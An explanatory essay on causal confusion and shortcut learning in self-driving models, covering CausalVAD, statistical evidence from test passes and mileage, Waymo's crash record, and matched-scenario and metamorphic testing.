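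Vision-language models have another possible shortcut, because the wording of a question and general knowledge of traffic may be enough to suggest a plausible answer. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, a benchmark that tests these models with degraded or missing images. Tang and colleagues cite the paper's warning that an explanation may sound plausible but have no connection to how the model made its decision. In their own example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car. The model Senna planned a safe manoeuvre but attributed it to low clearance under an overpass, a problem that did not exist. The researchers selected this scene, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often.

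### CausalVAD's correction and what it gained

CausalVAD is meant to remove wrong cues from a recent kind of end-to-end model. Tang and colleagues started from VAD, which turns camera images into a top-down map of features, identifies objects and road elements, predicts how other road users will move, and then plans a path. They drew these steps as a causal graph and looked for common causes that could create misleading links.

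If other cars in the training data brake mainly at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at junctions whether or not another car is braking. It might then slow for an empty junction, or react too late to a car that brakes somewhere else. A perception system can make a similar error, such as recognising a pedestrian partly by the pushchair that often appears nearby.

The standard correction in causal statistics is the backdoor adjustment,

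P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where S is the cue of interest, Y is the action, and Z is the context that affects both. Take S to be a braking neighbour and Z to be whether the car is at a junction. Suppose a human driver brakes in 90 per cent of the cases in which a neighbour brakes at a junction, and in 50 per cent of those on the open road. If 80 per cent of all neighbour braking in the data happens at junctions, then drivers brake in 82 per cent of the recorded cases with a braking neighbour. But if junctions make up only 20 per cent of driving, the adjusted figure is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 58 per cent. The difference comes from junctions and not from the neighbour's braking.

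Nobody has a complete list of contexts for real driving, so Tang and colleagues approximated one. They ran an already trained VAD model over the training data and grouped its internal representations into clusters: 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the movement of other road users. They then trained a new model from scratch with added modules, which estimate how much of each representation the typical contexts can predict and subtract part of it. For the representations that feed prediction and planning, the step is

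S_clean = S_in − G ⊗ C

where C is the part predictable from context and G is a learned gate that sets how much of it to remove. The gate matters because context is sometimes a good reason to act, and a junction with a blocked view does call for lower speed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method approximates the adjustment and doesn't prove that the model has found the true causes.

They compared it mainly with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD on which they built it:

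| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average path error on nuScenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collision rate on nuScenes | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Path error when turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Path error with the speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Path error with the speed input set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |
| Success rate in closed-loop Bench2Drive | 14.2% | 19.4% |

The improvement on turns is useful evidence, because about three quarters of nuScenes scenes involve driving straight ahead and a model can do well on them by defaulting to driving straight. The gain in closed-loop driving is smaller. CausalVAD still failed four out of five Bench2Drive routes, while DriveMoE, another model in the comparison, completed 48.6 per cent. ORION has a lower path error than CausalVAD, at 0.34 metres in Tang and colleagues' own table, although they write that CausalVAD's is the lowest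 of all.

The CausalVAD paper also presents the speed tests as evidence that its model depends less on the car's own motion. CausalVAD's error grew less than VAD-tiny's in absolute terms, but the relative increases are nearly the same when the speed reads zero, with VAD-tiny's error becoming 9.4 times as large and CausalVAD's 8.9 times. The relative increases differ clearly only at the extreme false speed of 100 metres per second. Some of the added error isn't a sign of a shortcut, because a planner that believes the car is stationary should plan a shorter path. The paper's supplement also describes VAD-tiny as having no input for the car's own status, which is hard to reconcile with a test that alters its speed.

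Another test added noise to the models' representations of other road users and of the map. At the highest level of map noise, VAD-tiny's path error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 0.86 metres. A planner that made little use of the map would also be stable in this way. The low collision rate makes that less worrying, but the noise test measures only whether the planned path stays stable under noise, not whether it responds to meaningful changes in the map.

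### Whether scale, closed-loop training and better benchmarks remove these errors

A developer could object that most of these failures come from older technology. The models were small by present standards, learned from recordings without driving during training, and were evaluated with tests that later benchmarks have improved on. Each change since then does remove part of the problem.

More data helps if it includes situations in which the right and wrong cues call for different actions. A large fleet will eventually record red lights without queues and stop signs that a driver noticed late, and a model that relies on the wrong cue will make errors on those frames. If such frames are rare, however, they have little effect on the average loss. The inertia failures in Codevilla's study increased when the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours, and Bansal and colleagues found that even 30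 million examples were not enough for pure imitation. Both results are old and come from much smaller models than today's, so they don't establish that the trend continues at current scale, but they do show that knowing how much data a model was trained on is a poor substitute for knowing how varied that data was.

Developers can also create the missing variety. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) trained a model on real driving videos to predict whether the driver would stop or go. In scenes where the driver kept going, they masked out a random road user and kept the label "go". They reasonably assumed that removing someone who had not affected the driver would not change the driver's decision. To find what caused a stop, they removed one road user at a time and picked the one whose removal shifted the prediction most towards "go".

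With this training, their full model picked the road user that human annotators had marked as the cause in 49.2 per cent of test frames with a crossing vehicle, up from 39.9 per cent. For crossing pedestrians the figure rose from 27.4 to 35.7 per cent, on only 84 frames. In most of the pedestrian frames, either the largest effect still did not come from the marked pedestrian or the model's box did not match the pedestrian's position well enough. They could not treat the scenes with stops in the same way, because if a car is waiting behind another at a red light, removing the car in front does not make it right to go.

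More recently, *GABRIL* (2025) proposed using human gaze in training, also to reduce causal confusion in imitation learning. Li, Chan and Chen had cautioned that gaze is noisy and that what drivers look at may not be what influences them.

Closed-loop training deals more directly with reliance on the brake light and the trail of past positions. A model that brakes only when it is already braking will crash in simulation, and training can penalise the crash. De Haan and colleagues found support for this with a method that learns by comparing its own behaviour in the environment with the expert's. Adding the previous action to the method's inputs made no significant difference on the simulated Hopper robot. But the method needed about 1,500 trial runs, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

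Cues in the surroundings are harder to remove through practice in a simulator. Such practice breaks the link between a car's past and present braking, because the car now produces both, but painted stripes remain a reliable cue if every simulated crossing has them. Similarly, a model that follows the route without checking the road will earn full reward until someone supplies a wrong route.

Better benchmarks expose errors but do not correct them. On the hardest task of the original CARLA benchmark, Codevilla's best model succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes under training conditions and 90 per cent in a new town with new weather. On the researchers' own benchmark, which ended an episode at any serious collision, the corresponding figures in dense traffic were 42 and 24 per cent. The researchers found the inertia problem by examining why the cars had failed to arrive, since the stricter test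 did not identify the cue.

### Research models and deployed vehicles

The evidence for causal confusion comes almost entirely from research models. CausalVAD shows that a 2026 model still plans badly when its speed input is wrong, but that model builds on a small version of a 2023 design and has no independent collision check. The Baidu model ran only in simulation, and the simulator supplied the traffic-light states. ChauffeurNet, which also drove a real Waymo test car, is the closest to a commercial system. However, its developers wrote at the time that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and its results do not represent the software in Waymo's current robotaxis.

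None of these experiments tested a vehicle that now carries passengers. Deployed systems have protections that the research models lacked, including far more varied data, training in reactive simulation and separate layers that can block a dangerous path. A blocking layer can limit the harm when a wrong cue leads the car to plan a dangerous path, but it doesn't help when a wrong cue keeps the car stopped at a green light.

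Crash and recall reports are of limited help in identifying wrong cues, because they usually describe what a vehicle did, not which cue it used. The Zoox recall over heavy smoke, for instance, concerned software that might not detect a hazard, which is a different fault from relying on the wrong cue. To find a wrong cue in a deployed system, someone has to change the car's inputs one at a time, as Bansal and colleagues did with stop signs, and usually only the developer has the access to do that.

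## How much a passed test proves

Without that kind of access, an examiner has to judge the car by its test results. A pass is evidence that the car acted for the right reason only to the extent that a car using a shortcut would probably have failed. If a car using a shortcut would also have passed, the examiner learns that the tested car can stop at a crossing but very little about why it stopped.

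The likelihood ratio puts a number on this by comparing how probable a pass is under each hypothesis:

LR = P(pass | right reason) / P(pass | shortcut)

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in, each pass multiplies the odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

The odds here are the probability that the car acts for the right reason divided by the probability that it uses the shortcut. A ratio of 1 leaves these odds unchanged.

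The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a closely related idea, the severe test. On her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. At the crossing, the severity of the test is roughly the probability that a shortcut car fails it. Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not use the odds. But in both approaches, a pass is valuable because few shortcut cars would pass.

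### The crossing test in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a car that responds to the pedestrian passes an ordinary crossing test 99 per cent of the time. A car that responds only to the painted stripes passes 95 per cent of the time, because the stripes are nearly always visible. In a better test, where the pedestrian appears without the usual stripes, the second car passes only 20 per cent of the time.

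| | Ordinary test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Right-reason car passes | 99% | 99% |
| Stripes car passes | 95% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of one pass | 1.04 | 4.95 |
| Number of independent passes | 20 | 3 |
| Odds afterwards, starting from even | 2.3 to 1 | 121 to 1 |

After 20 passes in the ordinary test, there is still about a 30 per cent chance that the car is following the stripes. After just three passes in the better test, the chance is under 1 per cent. Getting it that low with the ordinary test would take 117 passes in a row, and even a car that drives for the right reasons has only a 31 per cent chance of achieving that.

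A failure in the ordinary test is more informative than a pass. A stripes car is five times as likely to fail as a right-reason car, so one failure cancels the evidence from about 39 passes. An examiner who lets a developer rerun a failed test and submit only the pass therefore discards the most useful result.

The starting odds matter too. If only one car in ten of this kind acts for the right reason, the odds that a car does so after passing the better test three times are about 13 to 1, instead of 121 to 1. With the same starting odds, a car that passes the ordinary test twenty times probably still follows the stripes.

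A harder problem is that the ratio differs for every shortcut. A test without stripes is hard to pass for a car that relies on stripes, but a car that copies its neighbour will pass whenever the neighbour brakes. The odds of 121 to 1 are therefore against only one wrong reason. An examiner can repeat the calculation for other known shortcuts, but can't estimate how often a car would pass by using a shortcut nobody has thought of.

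### Why a million simulator runs may add nothing

Multiplying by the ratio once per pass is correct only if the passes are independent, meaning that, for a given kind of car, the result of one run doesn't change the probabilities for the next. Simulator runs often aren't independent. If the software and the scene are identical and neither contains randomness, the second run must end the same way as the first. Both kinds of car would repeat their pass, so the second pass has a ratio of 1.

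Varying the scene helps only if the variation affects the shortcut. Suppose the car that relies on stripes fails at 5 per cent of real crossings because the paint there has worn away. A simulator that varies the weather, the pedestrian's clothes and the traffic over a million runs, but never the paint, will produce none of those failures, so twenty real crossings in different towns would be better evidence.

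By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). The simulated miles let engineers find many faults, but they did not provide 500 times as much evidence as the road miles. Statisticians have studied how to draw conclusions from dependent tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Salako and Zhao on demonstrating reliability with "possibly correlated tests". Such methods can keep an assessor from giving the runs too much weight, but they cannot show how the system handles conditions missing from the tests, such as worn paint.

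### How many miles without a death

Road driving avoids the simulator's sameness, so a developer might prefer to cite a long distance driven safely. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no worse than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If F is as high as the human rate, this is the probability that the cars get through the test by luck. Kalra and Paddock defined the confidence level C as one minus that probability:

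C = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

With C = 0.95 and F = 0.0000000109, the top of the fraction is about −3.00 and the bottom is almost exactly −F, which gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would invalidate the result. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive until they had been involved in about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

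Testing for common harms takes much less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the same formula a car would have to drive about 4 million miles without an injury.

In Mayo's terms, 275 million miles without a death is a severe test of the claim that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, because a deadlier fleet would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe this kind of confidence as a measure of how strongly the test challenges an unreliable system.

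A record of 275 million miles without a death may still be a weak test of the cars' reasons, because ordinary driving exposes a shortcut only when the shortcut and the right cue call for different actions. Suppose a shortcut causes one death in every billion miles. Cars that use it, and have no other fault, have a 76 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. They would also be about eleven times safer than the human average, but that rate applies only to the roads on which they have been driven. It could be far higher in a city with worse road markings, and the record would not show this.

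### Adding prior evidence, and what an update does to old miles

An assessor usually has evidence besides the miles driven. For example, a developer may have verified a simple emergency-stop system by conventional methods that do not work for neural networks. A standard Bayesian calculation could combine this evidence with the road record, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate before the road test begins. Hardly anyone can justify one in full, and when the cars have had few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the unjustified parts of the prior.

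To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The main input is θ, the assessor's confidence that the car has already met an engineering goal ε, a death rate well below the acceptable rate p. The assessor also states a lowest possible death rate, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the car. Earlier versions, meant for systems such as nuclear protection, assumed no failures during the test, but the 2020 paper extended the method to allow for a few.

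For a record without deaths, the least favourable distribution puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal and everything else just above p. The result is then approximately

odds that the death rate is at most p = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

This has the same form as the calculation for the crossing. The first part is the starting odds, and the second is a likelihood ratio that grows with the number of miles.

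Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the goal be a rate a hundred times lower. To reach 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that the car meets the goal needs about 273 million miles without a death, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts at 90 per cent needs only 69 million, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs 476 million. Good evidence that a car acts for the right reasons could help justify a high starting confidence, which would greatly reduce the driving needed. But the reduction is justified only if the starting confidence is. If the assessor started at 90 per cent when only 50 was justified, the confidence justified after 69 million miles is 68 per cent, not 95.

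All these calculations assume that neither the car nor its use changes. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list message in which Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, states this assumption while defending the RAND calculation. Real software changes all the time, but Zhao and colleagues think a constant rate may still be a fair approximation if a separate safety system, which the engineers have not changed, is mainly responsible for preventing deaths.

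For a new architecture or a thoroughly retrained network, they treat the death rates before and after the change as two separate unknowns. The old miles count only as far as the assessor can justify a belief about how the two rates are related. For a learned driver, that belief is hard to justify from driving results alone, because retraining can change which cues the network uses. Codevilla's two models differed only in their random seed, yet they made different mistakes.

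### The argument that outcomes suffice

Many engineers and officials would find this concern with reasons excessive. Their position runs roughly as follows:

1. Vehicle regulators are there to limit harm.
2. They can measure harm, by counting crashes, injuries and deaths per mile.
3. Once they know that a vehicle does little harm, its reasons make no further difference to anyone's safety.
4. So regulators need not ask about reasons.

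The best evidence for this position is Waymo's safety record. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. Broken down by type, the crashes with any injury were:

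| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

These are the company's own figures, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require, publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers for crashes a person would typically report to the police, and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and, according to Carrier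 Management (2026), is based on 64 driverless crashes.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison therefore mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with the claims record of the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

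The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two further limits of the IIHS study. The study doesn't cover freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, and robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies to the second point that its figures count anyone hurt in the crash, inside or outside the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 per cent. That seems a good reply, since an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car.

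The record is even some evidence about the reasons for the fleet's behaviour. Pedestrians often cross where there are no stripes, so a fleet that stopped only for painted crossings would very likely have injured more of them. When two cues often appear separately in city traffic, as pedestrians and painted crossings do, 271 million miles is a demanding test of which one the fleet responds to.

People who judge self-driving cars by their outcomes can add that keeping them off the road can also cause harm. If Waymo's estimate is right and its rides replaced ordinary driving, a regulator who had barred its cars until somebody proved that they acted for the right reasons would have allowed 841 more crashes with injuries.

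The second premise is weaker than it looks, though. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the institute could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, which discloses its mileage voluntarily, because other companies do not have to disclose theirs. The researchers also had to read 736 crash reports to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and they kept about 22 per cent. They don't think this method can keep up with growing fleets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, which covers every company that reports crashes but cannot show how often any of them crashes. Regulators can therefore measure harm in principle, but at present they can do it well only for Waymo.

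### Where outcomes run out

The third premise, that reasons make no further difference, matters most for Braisher's question. It is plausible for a large fleet that keeps running the same software on the same streets, but much less plausible in four situations that regulators regularly face.

Under type approval, the authority has to decide before deployment, when there is no public record to consult. It can look at driving with human monitors on board, but the monitors prevent some of the crashes it would want to count. A gradual launch with a small fleet is a reasonable compromise, and in-service monitoring can later correct a bad decision, but somebody still has to decide that the first cars are safe enough. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check after deployment and says that it uses its safety framework and safety case to judge whether new software is ready.

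**New cities.** The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco, but 4 per cent above it in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's own later data show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there, so the early figure may have been chance, though nobody could have known this from that figure at the time. Waymo's success in five metropolitan areas makes success in a sixth American city more likely. It is weaker evidence about London and Munich, where Waymo plans to start its European service, because road markings, signs and driving habits differ there. None of the cities in the record has much snow either. A car that relied on local markings could have the same crash rate in Phoenix as one that responded to pedestrians, and still do much worse in London.

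**Updates.** Waymo's statistics pool all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. The company notes that researchers have long pooled data this way, for example to study emergency braking across several manufacturers. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether a technology helps, but it doesn't show whether the latest release is as good as the one before. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. That is close to the present 82 per cent, so years of updates have not obviously made the cars worse.

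A large fleet can also check a new version quickly for common harms. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If it released new software every month, each version would drive nearly 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 63 crashes with injuries and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 11, so a serious decline in safety would be noticeable. Serious injuries are too rare to check this quickly. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries in its whole record. If an update made them five times as frequent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of a month without any.

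Waymo's total mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's bound of 275 million miles, which looked out of reach for test fleets in 2016. But the bound applies only to an unchanged system that has had no fatal crash, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Simulation lets developers study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. In simulated reconstructions of 72 fatal incidents, Waymo reported that its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose manoeuvre led to the death, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These scenes test human weaknesses severely, because a human driver failed in each one. They may not reveal that a system relies on a shortcut, since a car that relies on painted stripes would do well in any scene where the paint was fresh.

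Rare failures can also affect a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. Cars with the same software share the same shortcuts, so a change such as a new style of road marking could mislead all of them in the same week. A crash rate averaged over past years would not show this risk.

In all four situations, the regulator needs to predict harm, and knowing the car's reasons helps. We can accept the first premise, since limiting harm is a good enough motive for asking about reasons. The argument does establish that reasons matter less as relevant miles accumulate. It also justifies requiring anyone who proposes a test of reasons to show that it predicts harm better than the crash record, because a test that doesn't would delay useful cars without any benefit.

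### Why a short test is enough for a human driver

Most countries license human drivers after a theory test and a short practical drive. The examiner doesn't repeat the drive with a pedestrian removed or a crossing repainted, or require 275 million miles of driving. If this is enough for people, a developer might fairly ask why a car should need more testing.

The formula for the odds suggests an answer. A short drive has a likelihood ratio near 1 for people too, but the starting odds that a person acts for the right reasons are very high. Almost nobody who stops for a pedestrian at a crossing is responding to the painted markings instead of the pedestrian. The examiner knows this beforehand, so the test can concentrate on steering, observation and judgement of speed.

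Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, describe part of what the examiner takes for granted. Human drivers decide when a rule calls for discretion on the basis of "experience, training and a general understanding of the road environment". The examiner borrows several other assumptions as well:

- The candidate has spent years as a pedestrian and recognises people in any clothing, posture or light.
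- The candidate knows that a collision hurts people, wants to avoid one and faces punishment for causing one.
- The candidate's mind works much like those of the millions who took the test before, so the examiner knows which mistakes to look for.
- The candidate will be much the same person next month, apart from gaining experience.

None of these holds automatically for a learned driver. It may recognise pedestrians only in the forms its training data contained, and an update can change how it drives overnight. Reed and colleagues argued that a system trained on examples would not work out why a behaviour is right, and so would have no principle to apply in a new situation. They wrote before developers began building driving systems on models trained on large amounts of general text and images. Such a model may contain some of the missing background knowledge, but an examiner can count on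 that knowledge only if the system's driving depends on it.

The human driving test also proves less than the comparison implies. Kalra and Paddock cite 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 and an official estimate that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes. Presumably most of the drivers involved had passed a test. A licence is decent evidence that a person can drive and knows what to stop for, but it is poor evidence that the person will be sober and awake, and society relies on police, courts and insurers for that.

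The automated car has one advantage over a human candidate, because a result for a fixed version of a network applies to every car that runs it on the same hardware, not just to one driver. It is therefore worth spending far more on one examination than any licensing authority could spend on a learner, and using tests that a network relying on a shortcut would probably fail.

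## Designing test scenarios that tell reasons apart

Ordinary traffic rarely produces scenes in which a shortcut and the right cue would lead to different actions, so an examiner usually has to build them. The basic tool is a set of matched scenarios, identical except for one cue. If the car responds differently, the examiner can attribute the difference to that cue.

### Building a matched pair

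The examiner first lists everything that might make the car stop. At the crossing, the list includes the pedestrian, the neighbouring car that slows down, the painted stripes and the test car's own earlier braking. The examiner then runs the scenario twice, changing one cue and keeping everything else fixed, including the light, the other traffic and the way the test car approaches. If every run starts at a steady 40 km/h, for example, earlier braking can't explain a stop. The examiner compares the two responses using a tolerance chosen beforehand. If the software's output varies from run to run, each version needs several runs. The comparison tests sensitivity if the change should alter the car's action, and invariance if it shouldn't.

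Real roads don't allow a strict comparison, because the exact same traffic situation never recurs. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that each recorded driving episode has only one outcome, and gets the missing outcome by rerunning the same simulated world in CARLA. On a test track, an examiner can approximate a strict comparison by using a dummy pedestrian and covering the crosswalk stripes.

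Holding everything else fixed is harder than it sounds. In one set of simulated drone tests, engineers rotated all the objects around the landing site, which should have made no difference, but left the sun where it was. In some orientations a shadow then fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The engineers had found a real weakness in its vision system, but it involved shadows, not rotation.

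### Eight versions of the crossing

Three cues, each present or absent, give eight crossing scenarios. If the place where people cross is in clear view and the test car approaches at a steady speed, the correct action is to stop in scenarios 1 to 4 and drive on in scenarios 5 to 8. The table shows what five types of car would do.

| | Pedestrian | Neighbour slows | Stripes | Stops for pedestrians | Copies neighbour | Stops for stripes | Stops for pedestrians only on stripes | Stops for pedestrian or neighbour |
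|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Stop | Stop | Go | Go | Stop |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Stop | Go | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Stop | Go | Go | Go | Stop |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Go | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Go | Stop | Go | Go | Stop |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Go | Go | Stop | Go | Go |
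| 8 | No | No | No | Go | Go | Go | Go | Go |

Scenario 1 is the usual test. All five cars stop in it, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1 against every wrong type in the table. Scenario 8 doesn't separate the five cars either, although it would expose a car that stops everywhere.

The most useful scenarios are 4, in which the pedestrian is the only cue, and 5, which has every cue except the pedestrian. Only the car that stops just for pedestrians passes both. The car that needs both a pedestrian and stripes fails scenario 4, the car that also stops for its neighbour fails scenario 5, and the two cars that ignore pedestrians fail both. The examiner can tell those two apart by adding scenario 7, where only the car that responds to stripes will stop.

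The examiner has to remove the pedestrian both from the usual scene, which compares scenario 1 with scenario 5, and from a scene without stripes. A car that recognises pedestrians only on stripes would correctly stop in scenario 1 and drive on in scenario 5, but it would fail to stop for somebody on an unmarked road.

There are 256 ways to assign "stop" or "go" to the eight scenarios, and only one is correct. Scenarios 4 and 5 are enough to test for it if adding a cue never turns a stop into a go. A car that stops for a lone pedestrian must then also stop in scenarios 1, 2 and 3, and a car that ignores the neighbour and the stripes together must also ignore each one alone. The assumption is plausible, but it can fail. A network might mistake a slowing neighbour on an unmarked road for a car about to park, and drive past it into the pedestrian in scenario 2. Eight runs take little time in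 simulation, so there is little reason to rely on the assumption there. On a track, where each run takes longer, it makes sense to stage scenarios 4 and 5 first.

### Metamorphic testing

The examiner knows the correct action in each crossing scenario, but in other driving situations often nobody does. A bend in the rain, for instance, has no single correct steering angle, and writing down the right response to every possible camera image would amount to writing the driving program by hand. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct.

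Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a relation between two outputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form,

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

where p is the program, i an input, f a change to the input and g the change that should follow in the output. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that the program's answer for −0.7 is the same number with the opposite sign. For a car, f might add light rain to an image, and g would leave the steering angle as it was. A relation of this kind is an invariance test. Relations can also require a change, such as a lower speed when f puts a pedestrian in the road.

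An early application to driving was by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*. They took three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition to predict steering angles from camera images, then blurred, brightened, tilted or shifted the images, or added fog or rain. Because a car can safely steer a little differently, they counted an error only if the result broke the relation

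(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the angle the human driver chose, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images. With λ set to 5, they found 6,339 errors. On inspection, they judged 130 of these to be false alarms, where the steering was safe.

The total depends heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut the errors in rain from 6,133 to 63 for the same networks. One network's errors in fog also account for 4,112 of the 6,339. The relation uses the human driver's angle as a reference, so it isn't purely a comparison of two outputs. The study is good evidence that fog and rain could cause these networks to make errors, but the total is a poor guide to how often they would do so on a road.

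A test of Baidu's Apollo software in early 2018 came closer to a complete driving system. It examined the part that detects obstacles from lidar data, which consists of the points where laser pulses bounced off something. The researchers added random points outside the area where the car could drive. Such points might represent insects or dust, and should never stop the software from detecting an obstacle on the road. The researchers used 1,000 recorded frames for each number of added points, and a frame normally contained more than 100,000 points.

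| Extra points | Frames in which the number of detected obstacles fell |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, adding just ten points made Apollo stop detecting a pedestrian, an error Baidu's engineers confirmed. The method's main strength is that the researchers needed no list of the obstacles that were really there. But a relation can hold while both outputs are wrong. If Apollo had missed the pedestrian both before and after the researchers added the points, it would have passed this test.

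### Matched tests of recent driving models

Later studies apply the same idea to end-to-end and vision-language-action models. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short closed-loop routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a standard scenario. The other has the same location and traffic, with one change that did not appear in the models' training data, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Some changes, such as a traffic cone in the next lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement, should not affect how a model drives.

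On average, the success rate of the seven learned models was 22.8 per cent lower on the changed routes than on the standard ones. The results for the four best models were:

| Driver | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that receives exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo, a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++, with camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
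| HiP-AD, with six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based program, for comparison | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based program had access to the simulator's own data. Its results show that a car could complete nearly all the changed routes, but not that every failure was due to a shortcut. A car that runs into an animal may respond to pedestrians for the right reason and simply never have learned about animals. Other failures are harder to excuse. In one scenario a wall blocked the road, in most versions with a picture of a road printed on it, and the combined scores of all four models fell from near the maximum to zero. TransFuser++ hit the wall too, even though it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it. When vehicles blocked the road in another scenario, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but still planned to drive on at full speed, so an examiner who read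 only its list of detected objects would have misjudged how it drove.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, edited the pedestrian out of the images, and compared six models' open-loop plans with and without the pedestrian. The recorded car was stationary in most scenes, so they also told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian was going to be. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9 per cent) qualified.

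The invented speeds may conflict with what the images show, but the rate was the same at the recorded speeds alone (1 case in 53). The open-loop design is a more serious limitation, because a real car would plan again many times on the way to the pedestrian and might respond to her later than these plans did.

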